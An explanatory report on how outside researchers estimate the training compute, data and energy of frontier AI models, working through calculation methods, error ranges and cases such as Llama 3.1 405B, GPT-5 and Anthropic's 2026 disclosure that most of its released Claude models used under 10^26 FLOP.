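# How reliable are outside estimates of the compute, data and energy used to train frontier AI models?

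## What is being estimated, and why must outsiders estimate it?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its developer trains it by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers. This training run uses chip time, data and electricity. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps the chips perform, gets the most attention because it has risen for years along with the abilities of the finished models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seldom publish any of these figures, so outsiders estimate them from partial evidence such as chip sales, power capacity, cloud bills, stock-exchange filings, and the model's price and test scores.

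### Units and stages

Training compute is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Large runs never reach full speed, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic is called utilisation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs in its method notes, *Estimation*. At 40 per cent, the A100 would perform about 7.5×10^19 useful FLOP in a week.

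Developers measure data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and model size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, described a model with 213 million parameters. Its training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI puts that run at about 7×10^18 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the scale now in dispute for frontier models, uses about 14 million times as much compute.

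Token and parameter counts are both easy to misread. A developer who trains on a 10-trillion-token dataset twice has trained on 20 trillion tokens, though the dataset contains only 10 trillion. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network. A model with 800 billion parameters might use 100 billion of them for each token, and only these active parameters count towards the compute.

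Electricity use also has a rate (power, in watts) and a total (energy, in watt-hours). An H100, the Nvidia chip that became the industry standard, draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling raise that to nearly 1,400 watts per chip, so 16,000 H100s need about 22 megawatts at peak. Running at that level for a day uses roughly 530 megawatt-hours.

Large fleets mix chips from several makers, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore uses H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. A thousand of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips count as 2,530 H100-equivalents, and a thousand of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as about 656. The ratings come from specification sheets, and chips with equal ratings can perform differently.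 The H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and slower links between chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) therefore assumes a utilisation of only 15 to 35 per cent when two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, pre-train models on it. The number format also matters, because an H100 runs 16-bit arithmetic at about half its 8-bit speed, but Epoch AI counts an operation in either format as one FLOP.

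A training run also has stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards the model for good outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could leave the later stages out of the count because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent to pre-training compute. That reason no longer holds. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that o1-high, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, had used less than 10 per cent as much compute for its reasoning training as GPT-4o had for pre-training, but that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months.

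Suppose pre-training takes 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning takes a tenth of that. The total is 1.1×10^26, and an outsider who misses the second stage underestimates it by about 9 per cent. If reinforcement learning grows tenfold, the total is 2×10^26 and the same outsider misses half of it. Even someone who knew how long the chips ran would struggle to convert that time into FLOP, because the model spends much of reinforcement learning generating answers, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for this stage in the body of their article but 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about the true figure.

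### Four quantities that people confuse

A headline about "a company's compute" may refer to the chips that exist worldwide, the chips the company holds, the chips it has switched on, or the computation that went into one model. These quantities differ by large factors.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It also estimates that Meta holds roughly a tenth of all AI compute, which would put the world total above 20 million H100-equivalents. By its estimates, OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

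Epoch AI follows the chain downwards for Google and Meta, which own most of the chips they use. The figures below are for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) |
| Operational | 3.42 (2.62–4.55) | 1.72 (1.31–2.29) |
| Available to the company's AI lab | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |

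Less than half of what each company owns reaches the lab that builds its frontier models. Some chips are not yet installed, and others rank advertisements or serve cloud customers. But the evidence for the lower rows is weaker than for the first. Epoch AI assumed, rather than observed, a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's sale and its use, and it calls its split between Meta's AI lab and the rest of Meta "pretty rough". Ownership can also understate how much a lab uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, and a chip that Anthropic rents from Google belongs in Google's first row and Anthropic's last.

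A single training run is smaller still. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, or 2 to 3 per cent of the roughly 500,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents it had by the end of that year. Denain and Wu attribute 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 to the final training runs of released models. Their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

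The run also differs in kind from the other three because its compute accumulates over time. A fleet is what a company has at a given moment. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16,000 H100s would need about six months to perform 10^26 FLOP. A million H100s would need three days, if they could all work on one model. The size of a fleet therefore sets an upper limit on a run's compute, but that limit is usually very high, so it is of little help in estimating the run that took place.

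### Who makes the estimates, and why the figures are secret

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates, along with its methods and much of its code. Industry analysts sell theirs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, SemiAnalysis used leaked data for its account of GPT-4's training, which described a run on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Independent researchers post their reasoning on forums such as LessWrong, and competitors estimate each other's computing capacity. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much data-centre capacity Anthropic had, and Epoch AI widened its error range because OpenAI had an interest in the answer. Governments get some numbers directly, since the European Union's AI Act requires providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP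 to notify the European Commission. Officials still need their own estimates to identify providers that should have notified the Commission but did not.

Developers could end most of this guesswork by publishing a few numbers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said labs keep training compute secret because disclosing it would hurt them competitively, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A rival who knows both what a model can do and how much compute it took to train can infer how good the developer's methods are. The same concern limits what invited inspectors may publish. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the independent evaluation group METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic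 described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..."

Disclosure has not improved steadily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, so individual companies are better evidence. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, reported 6×10^23 FLOP of compute and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, but neither figure a year later. With *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, however, Anthropic began to report how it divides its compute among uses.

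### What depends on the numbers

Forecasters treat compute as the driver of progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that compute and the length of tasks AI agents can complete have both grown exponentially since 2019, and they model what would happen to task length if compute growth slowed. Forecasters mainly need the growth rate, while lawmakers need the level for each model, because legal duties begin at a fixed number of FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for regulators because it correlates with capability and developers can calculate it before release. Planning for such laws also relies on outside estimates. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its database above 10^26 FLOP, and extrapolated that there would be around 30 such models by the start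 of 2027.

Export policy has applied to both chips and individual training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a United States framework, since rescinded, that placed requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The wider argument about China concerns total stocks of chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than many expect, partly because China is short of chips.

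Proposals to slow AI development by agreement place the greatest demands on these estimates. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. This includes compute for experiments, which estimates of a final training run leave out. Other plans rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If the true size needed is a quarter of the accepted figure, inspectors would be ignoring clusters that are large enough.

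### Error factors, intervals and bias

Estimates of an undisclosed training run can differ by multiples, so estimators express uncertainty as a factor by which to multiply or divide. A factor of 3 around 10^25 FLOP means anything from 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with factors of 3, 10 and 31 respectively. Each factor gives a 90 per cent interval, so about nine in ten true values should fall inside if the grading is sound. Epoch AI assigns the grades by judging which details are missing, and nobody can check most of them against the true values. It grades GPT-4 as speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time.

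The grades matter when judging whether a model exceeds a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If errors are equally likely in both directions, being 95 per cent sure that it does requires an estimate of at least 3×10^25 for an entry graded confident, and about 3×10^26 for one graded speculative.

Errors that fall in both directions partly cancel when estimates are averaged. If 25 estimates each carry an independent error factor of 3, their geometric mean carries a factor of only about 1.25. Averaging does not reduce a bias, an error that pushes every estimate the same way, however many models are included. Biases arise easily here because estimators fill the same gaps with the same assumptions. Denain and Wu build this into their calculation by applying a single utilisation figure and a single rental price to every model in each of 50,000 simulated draws, on the view that these reflect market conditions.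 A draw that sets utilisation too high therefore does so for every model.

Vladimir Nesov, an independent researcher, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26. Replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about that statement, Nesov now suspects that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic, not 8-bit as the guess had assumed, that utilisation when the model serves users was nearer 0.4 than 0.6 or 0.7, and that the model saw 60 tokens per active parameter, not 120. The new assumptions are guesses too, but together they cut the estimate to about a quarter. Nesov has also lowered a forecast for a 2027 frontier model from 6×10^27 FLOP to 1.5×10^27.

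## How do outsiders calculate the compute of a single training run?

Outsiders can calculate a training run's compute directly, either from the model's size and the amount of training data or by multiplying the chips' combined speed by the time they ran. Both methods need figures that developers usually withhold, so outsiders also infer compute from the finished model's test scores or from its price and speed.

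### Counting the arithmetic

When a language model reads a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Engineers call this the forward pass. In training, a backward pass follows. The chips work out how the error in the prediction depends on each parameter, and also how it depends on the inputs to each layer, so that they can repeat the job for the layer before. Each of these jobs costs another 2 FLOP per parameter. The total is 6, which gives the standard rule:

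training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A token counts each time the model processes it in training. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to several open models and estimates that Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.7×10^24 FLOP. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the total parameter count would greatly overstate the compute.

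Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI doubles the totals from these papers because chip makers count the pair as two operations when they rate their chips.

The rule also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each token with others in the text. This computation grows with the length of the text. In a benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia counts 2.17×10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or about 6.5 per parameter per token, so the rule is about 8 per cent too low at that length. Epoch AI still prefers counting operations whenever a developer publishes enough information, because the hardware calculation usually requires guessing the hardware's utilisation.

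### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware calculation has four terms:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI illustrates the calculation with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI said that training the largest version took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed that the chips used 16-bit arithmetic, for which a V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second, and that they averaged 30 per cent of that peak. Multiplying the average speed by the chip time gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

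The same calculation works for GPT-4's training, which SemiAnalysis described using leaked data. About 25,000 A100s running for 95 days at 33 per cent utilisation would perform 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.

Outsiders also have to guess how long the run lasted for most frontier models. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 90 to 165 days for one run that it thought had lasted from about May to September. Past runs offer some guidance. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods.

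Outsiders can also estimate compute from the cost of training when they don't know the number of chips or the training time. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large took 1.1×10^25 FLOP by dividing its known training cost by a cloud provider's rental price. Vague statements about cost produce wide ranges, such as the estimate of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was based on Anthropic's remark that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

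The hardware formula can be used to convert FLOP into chip-hours. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs 989×10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4×10^18 useful FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The same run would take 56 million hours at 50 per cent utilisation and 94 million at 30 per cent. With 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, it would take 35 million.

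### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to do both calculations. According to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta gives. The match is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because Meta may well have used the same rule.

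According to Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces, training the 405B model took 30.84 million H100-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is 4.4×10^25 FLOP, which is 16 per cent more than the operation count.

| Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8×10^25 |
| The same, with attention included at Nvidia's rate | 4.1×10^25 |
| H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation | 4.4×10^25 |
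| The same, with a tenth of the time lost to interruptions | 4.0×10^25 |

Attention accounts for about half of the gap, and interruptions may account for much of the rest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period but kept the chips training for more than 90 per cent of the time. Meta's published utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent applies only to the time when the chips were training. If the chip-hours on the model card include the stoppages, the hardware calculation has to come down by up to a tenth.

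A later stage of training has the opposite effect. Meta trained the model on about 800 billion further tokens in much longer sequences, which reached 131,072 tokens by the end. At that length, attention takes up to 16 times as much compute per token. If the 15.6 trillion excludes this stage, as Meta's description suggests, the operation count is missing another 2 to 5×10^24 FLOP. These corrections are as large as the gap itself, and nobody outside Meta can determine them exactly. Even when a developer is this open, outsiders can expect an uncertainty of about 10 or 20 per cent at best.

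Misreading the model card causes far larger errors. The card also gives a total of 39.3 million H100-hours, but that covers three models of different sizes. Using the total for the 405B model alone gives 5.6×10^25 FLOP. Also using the H100's 8-bit rating, although Meta trained in 16-bit, gives 1.1×10^26 FLOP, three times Meta's own figure.

### Working back from test scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score better on tests, so a model's score is some evidence of its compute. Using models whose compute it knows, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each test. For a model with undisclosed compute, it uses each curve to estimate the compute that would normally produce the observed score, then takes the median across tests.

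Compute estimates based on scores are less precise for high scores, because the curve flattens as scores approach 100 per cent. Suppose that ten times as much compute raises a score from 50 to 73 per cent. On the same curve, a rise from 50 to 52 per cent corresponds to 20 per cent more compute, and a rise from 90 to 92 per cent corresponds to 76 per cent more. A couple of lucky answers by a strong model can therefore change the estimate a lot.

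The curves also go out of date as developers learn to get higher scores from the same compute, so an old curve will overestimate a new model's compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, and on reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on how much computation they use while answering. Almost all frontier models now reason this way, so the method is of little use for estimating their training compute.

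To test the method, Epoch AI took models whose compute was known, hid the figure for one model at a time, and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6×10^25, about a third too low, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5×10^25, above the European Union's 10^25 threshold, but the true figure of 7.9×10^24 is below it. Epoch AI also warns researchers against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates are calculated from the scores.

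### Working back from price and speed

Larger models cost more to run, so outsiders can roughly estimate a model's size from its price. Processing a prompt takes only a forward pass, which uses 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Suppose a developer charges $1 per million input tokens, rents H100s at $2 an hour and runs them in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. If half the price is profit, the remaining 50 cents pays for 15 minutes on one chip, or about 9×10^17 FLOP. That is enough to process a million tokens with a model of about 445 billion active parameters. If the profit margin is 80 per cent, the remaining 20 cents is enough for a model of only about 180 billion.

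Output speed gives a separate clue to a model's size. To write each new token, the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory, which limits how large a fast model can be. Eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes a second. If they write 100 tokens a second for one customer, they can read at most about 270 gigabytes per token, so the model can have at most about 270 billion active parameters if they are stored in 8-bit form. A developer can exceed this limit by spreading the model over more chips, or by having a small model draft several tokens that the large one then checks in a single pass.

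Besides the model's size, the rule for counting operations requires the number of training tokens, which outsiders often estimate by assuming a fixed number of tokens per active parameter. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, while the figures in *UberWeb* imply 4,500 for Qwen3-8B. Developers train small models on far more data than their size seems to call for, to make them as good as possible while keeping them cheap to run. Frontier models are probably closer to the Llama figure, but Nesov revised his assumption for Anthropic's Opus 4 from 120 to 60, which shows how uncertain these ratios are.

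It also makes any error in size count twice. If the number of tokens is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, compute rises with the square of the parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens per parameter) × (active parameters)²

At 120 tokens per parameter, the 445-billion-parameter model above would have taken 1.4×10^26 FLOP to train and the 180-billion-parameter model 2.3×10^25. Assuming a profit margin of 50 rather than 80 per cent therefore raises the compute estimate sixfold.

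### An undisclosed case: GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 5×10^25 FLOP. Outsiders have to guess every quantity behind such a figure. The inputs below are one illustrative set that produces the GPT-5 estimate.

| Input | Assumed value | What an outsider can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | Price, speed and the size of comparable models |
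| Pre-training tokens | 60 trillion | Open models, such as Qwen3 at 36 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning stage | 40 per cent of pre-training compute | DeepSeek's R1-Zero, at about 20 per cent |

Pre-training takes 6 × 100 billion active parameters × 60 trillion tokens, or 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning adds 1.4×10^25. A model with 150 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens gives the same total. The R1-Zero figure comes from Epoch AI. Doubling that share for a later model is a plausible guess only because reinforcement learning was growing so fast.

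The case that GPT-5 used a fairly modest amount of training compute rests largely on OpenAI's incentives. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later stages. New methods for training models to reason then let developers match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. On this account, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time to apply those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one. The article illustrates the saving with a pre-training cost of $200 million for GPT-4.5, but a footnote suggests that the true cost was slightly below the $500 million or so spent on Grok 4. Such loose figures can support a claim about which model used more compute, but they are weak evidence of how much it used.

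Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5, but the point estimates alone would not justify that confidence. One Epoch AI list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, only 28 per cent above the GPT-5 figure. If both estimates had independent error factors of 3, the chance that GPT-4.5 used more would be about 60 per cent. The rest of Epoch AI's confidence has to come from the argument about OpenAI's incentives.

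Some later evidence fits that argument. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how well the company's models predicted text from its internal code after pre-training alone, measured as a loss, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out a few months after GPT-5. That suggests OpenAI did not greatly strengthen its pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

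However, loss is only indirect evidence of compute, because a better training method can reach the same loss with less compute. As Kaplan points out, pre-training loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it cannot help estimate the last row of the table.

### How the errors combine

The inputs multiply together, and so do their errors. If an estimate has two inputs that could each be wrong by a factor of 2 and a third that could be wrong by 1.4, the result is wrong by a factor of 5.6 when all three err in the same direction. Independent errors seldom all do. For those, the combined error factor F comes from adding the squares of the logarithms:

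ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²]

Suppose the parameters and tokens in the GPT-5 table each have a 90 per cent range of a factor of 2 either way. Suppose also that reinforcement learning used anything from almost no compute to as much as pre-training, which puts the total within a factor of about 1.4 of the assumed one. Combining these errors in the same way gives a factor of 2.8, or a range of 1.8×10^25 to 1.4×10^26 FLOP. If the estimator instead set the tokens as a multiple of the parameters, any error in the parameter count would count twice, and the factor would rise to 4.9, for a range of about 10^25 to 2.5×10^26 FLOP.

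Those factors of 2 are also guesses. If the parameter and token counts could each be wrong by a factor of 4, the combined error would be a factor of 7, or 23 if the token count depends on the parameter count.

Estimates are much more precise when the hardware is known. If an outsider knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.5, and knows that the run lasted 90 to 165 days at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 1.8. That assumes the number format is known. If it isn't, the estimate is either right or out by a factor of 2, and giving both values is clearer than widening the range around a value in between. An operation count doesn't have this problem because it is the same in either format.

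Epoch AI grades such uncertainties by the width of a 90 per cent interval: confident (a factor of 3), likely (a factor of 10) or speculative (a factor of 31). An estimate is still graded confident if the only missing input is utilisation. MedBERT, a medical language model, is graded likely. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. Together, those two unknowns could change the estimate by a factor of 4. Speculative estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time. Each model gets a single grade for its compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade implies.

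Not every published range follows this convention. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, 1×10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP, runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it is an 80 per cent interval. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent 90 per cent interval would be roughly 8×10^24 to 6×10^25 FLOP.

An error in the estimate for one model can carry over to the estimate for another. Inflection, an American start-up, said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4, though it was presumably guessing at GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI applied that percentage to its own GPT-4 estimate and got 8.4×10^24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5. But Inflection had reported 1.0×10^25 for its weaker predecessor, Inflection-2, so Epoch AI entered 1.0×10^25 for the newer model too. If that figure and the 40 per cent are both right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5×10^25 FLOP, about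 a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate.

### What belongs in the total

Even someone with full access to a developer's records would have to decide which arithmetic to count. When chips run short of memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass brings the total to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, of which 6 are useful. Utilisation normally includes only the useful part, so an outsider who instead uses a measure of how busy the chips were will overestimate useful compute by up to a third. Recomputation does not explain the Llama gap, because Meta avoided it when training on sequences of 8,192 tokens.

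Compute is harder to estimate for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate answers before it can train on them, and many of those answers are discarded. Generating an answer takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and training on it takes 6. Llama 3's later training did not use the more complex forms of reinforcement learning, but it shows how generation adds to the total. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta typically generated between 10 and 30 answers per prompt and kept the one that a separate scoring model rated best. If the answers were of similar length, generating them took 20 to 60 FLOP per parameter for every token kept, compared with 6 for one pass of training on that token. A count that covers only the training step would miss most of the computation, even before adding the scoring model's share.

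Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. Epoch AI reports that generating this synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training the model. Epoch AI's totals include pre-training and later training but not the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the European Union's rules count all three, so two estimates for the same model can differ even if neither contains a mistake.

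The choice matters even more in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent as much training compute. Counting BERT's training compute as part of DistilBERT's would make the figure more than 30 times as large.

A similar problem arises when a developer builds several products on one pre-trained model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same pre-training loss, about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, according to IT之家. OpenAI may have built all three on the same pre-trained model, though similar losses do not prove it. Epoch AI includes the pre-trained model's compute in the total for each model built on it. This makes sense for measuring the compute that went into one model, but adding up those totals to estimate how much computation a company's chips performed counts the shared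 pre-training more than once. If pre-training took 4×10^25 FLOP and three products each added 2×10^24, their totals would sum to 1.26×10^26 FLOP, but the chips would have performed only 4.6×10^25.

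## How far off have compute estimates been?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic said that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. It said it had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, its chief science officer, made these statements in an article on measuring AI progress, and McCandlish repeated them on social media. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside but thought the subject too important for secrecy.

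Anthropic's statement gives an upper limit for a group of models but no total for any of them. Anthropic adds that many used "considerably less", which could mean half the limit or a twentieth of it. An outsider can therefore reject an estimate of 3×10^26 for a model in the group, but cannot tell whether 8×10^25 or 2×10^25 is more accurate.

Anthropic did not name the exceptions either. Replying to backslashN, Nesov guesses that they include Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, and probably Opus 5.5, the September version of its next size down. Nesov puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below the ceiling. (Opus 4.5 came out in 2025, so Anthropic's statement covers it only if it shares its pre-training with a later release.) Opus 5.5 is the doubtful case. It scored 177.4 on Anthropic's capability index, above the 174.6 of Fable 5.1, released a month earlier, according to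 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That score makes it a natural candidate for a model that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. If it did, Nesov is wrong to count it among the exceptions.

It is also unclear what the figure counts. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that it includes reinforcement learning and other later training, but that leaves open whether it includes synthetic data and distillation. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, its total could be well under 10^26 counting only its own training, and well over 10^26 if Mythos 5's training is included. "Most" is ambiguous too, because several releases can share one pre-trained model, which is counted more than once if each release counts separately. The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心 reports three internal ones, the latest of which scored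 186.3 in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. Anthropic has not said how much compute any of the three took.

### Earlier remarks about Claude Sonnet

Anthropic had corrected outsiders twice before, both times about its mid-sized Sonnet models. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Recent reports had suggested billions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. If "a few" means two to five and Anthropic paid the equivalent of $2 per H100-hour, it bought 10 to 25 million hours. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 1.4 to 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

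A calculation posted on LessWrong in late 2024 had put the same model at 7×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. It assumed a cost of around $100 million, based on an earlier hint by Amodei. The post also gave a lower figure of 4×10^25, in case Anthropic had paid Amazon's higher prices. The estimate was therefore between 1.1 and 7 times too high. Much of that range comes from not knowing the price. If Anthropic had paid only $1 an hour, $50 million would have bought 7×10^25 FLOP, and the original estimate would have been about right.

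About a month later, Anthropic contacted the writer Ethan Mollick about an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the passage Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger. The wording implies that Mollick had classed it as one. Epoch AI's range for the model can't be used as a second test, because Epoch AI derived it from the company's remark about cost.

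It is also uncertain what that cost covered. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pre-training loss of about 0.279, so they may share one pre-trained model. If they do, the tens of millions of dollars for 3.7 could include the shared pre-training or only the training that came after it. On these assumptions the ceiling holds either way, because even $50 million for each of 3.5 and 3.7 would buy a total of only 7×10^25 FLOP at $2 an hour.

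People already disagreed about what to count for 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts SemiAnalysis's claim that Anthropic finished a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it private, and used it to write training data for Sonnet and to score Sonnet's answers. Amodei denied that a larger model was involved. If SemiAnalysis was right, the remark about cost leaves out a run that probably took more compute than Sonnet's own.

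### Nesov's estimate for Opus 4

Nesov's original estimate for the Opus 4 models was 3×10^26 FLOP. It is unusually easy to follow because Nesov published the assumptions behind it and then said which ones had changed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) assumes that frontier pre-training runs last three months at 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. With 50,000 H100s, that comes to 3.1×10^26 FLOP.

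Nesov estimated the number of chips from an Anthropic announcement. In late 2024 the company said that a cluster Amazon was building for it would have more than five times the computing power used to train its "current generation of leading AI models". Nesov took the cluster to be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s and divided by five to get 50,000. But Anthropic said "more than five times", so 50,000 is an upper limit, and the company did not say which models it meant.

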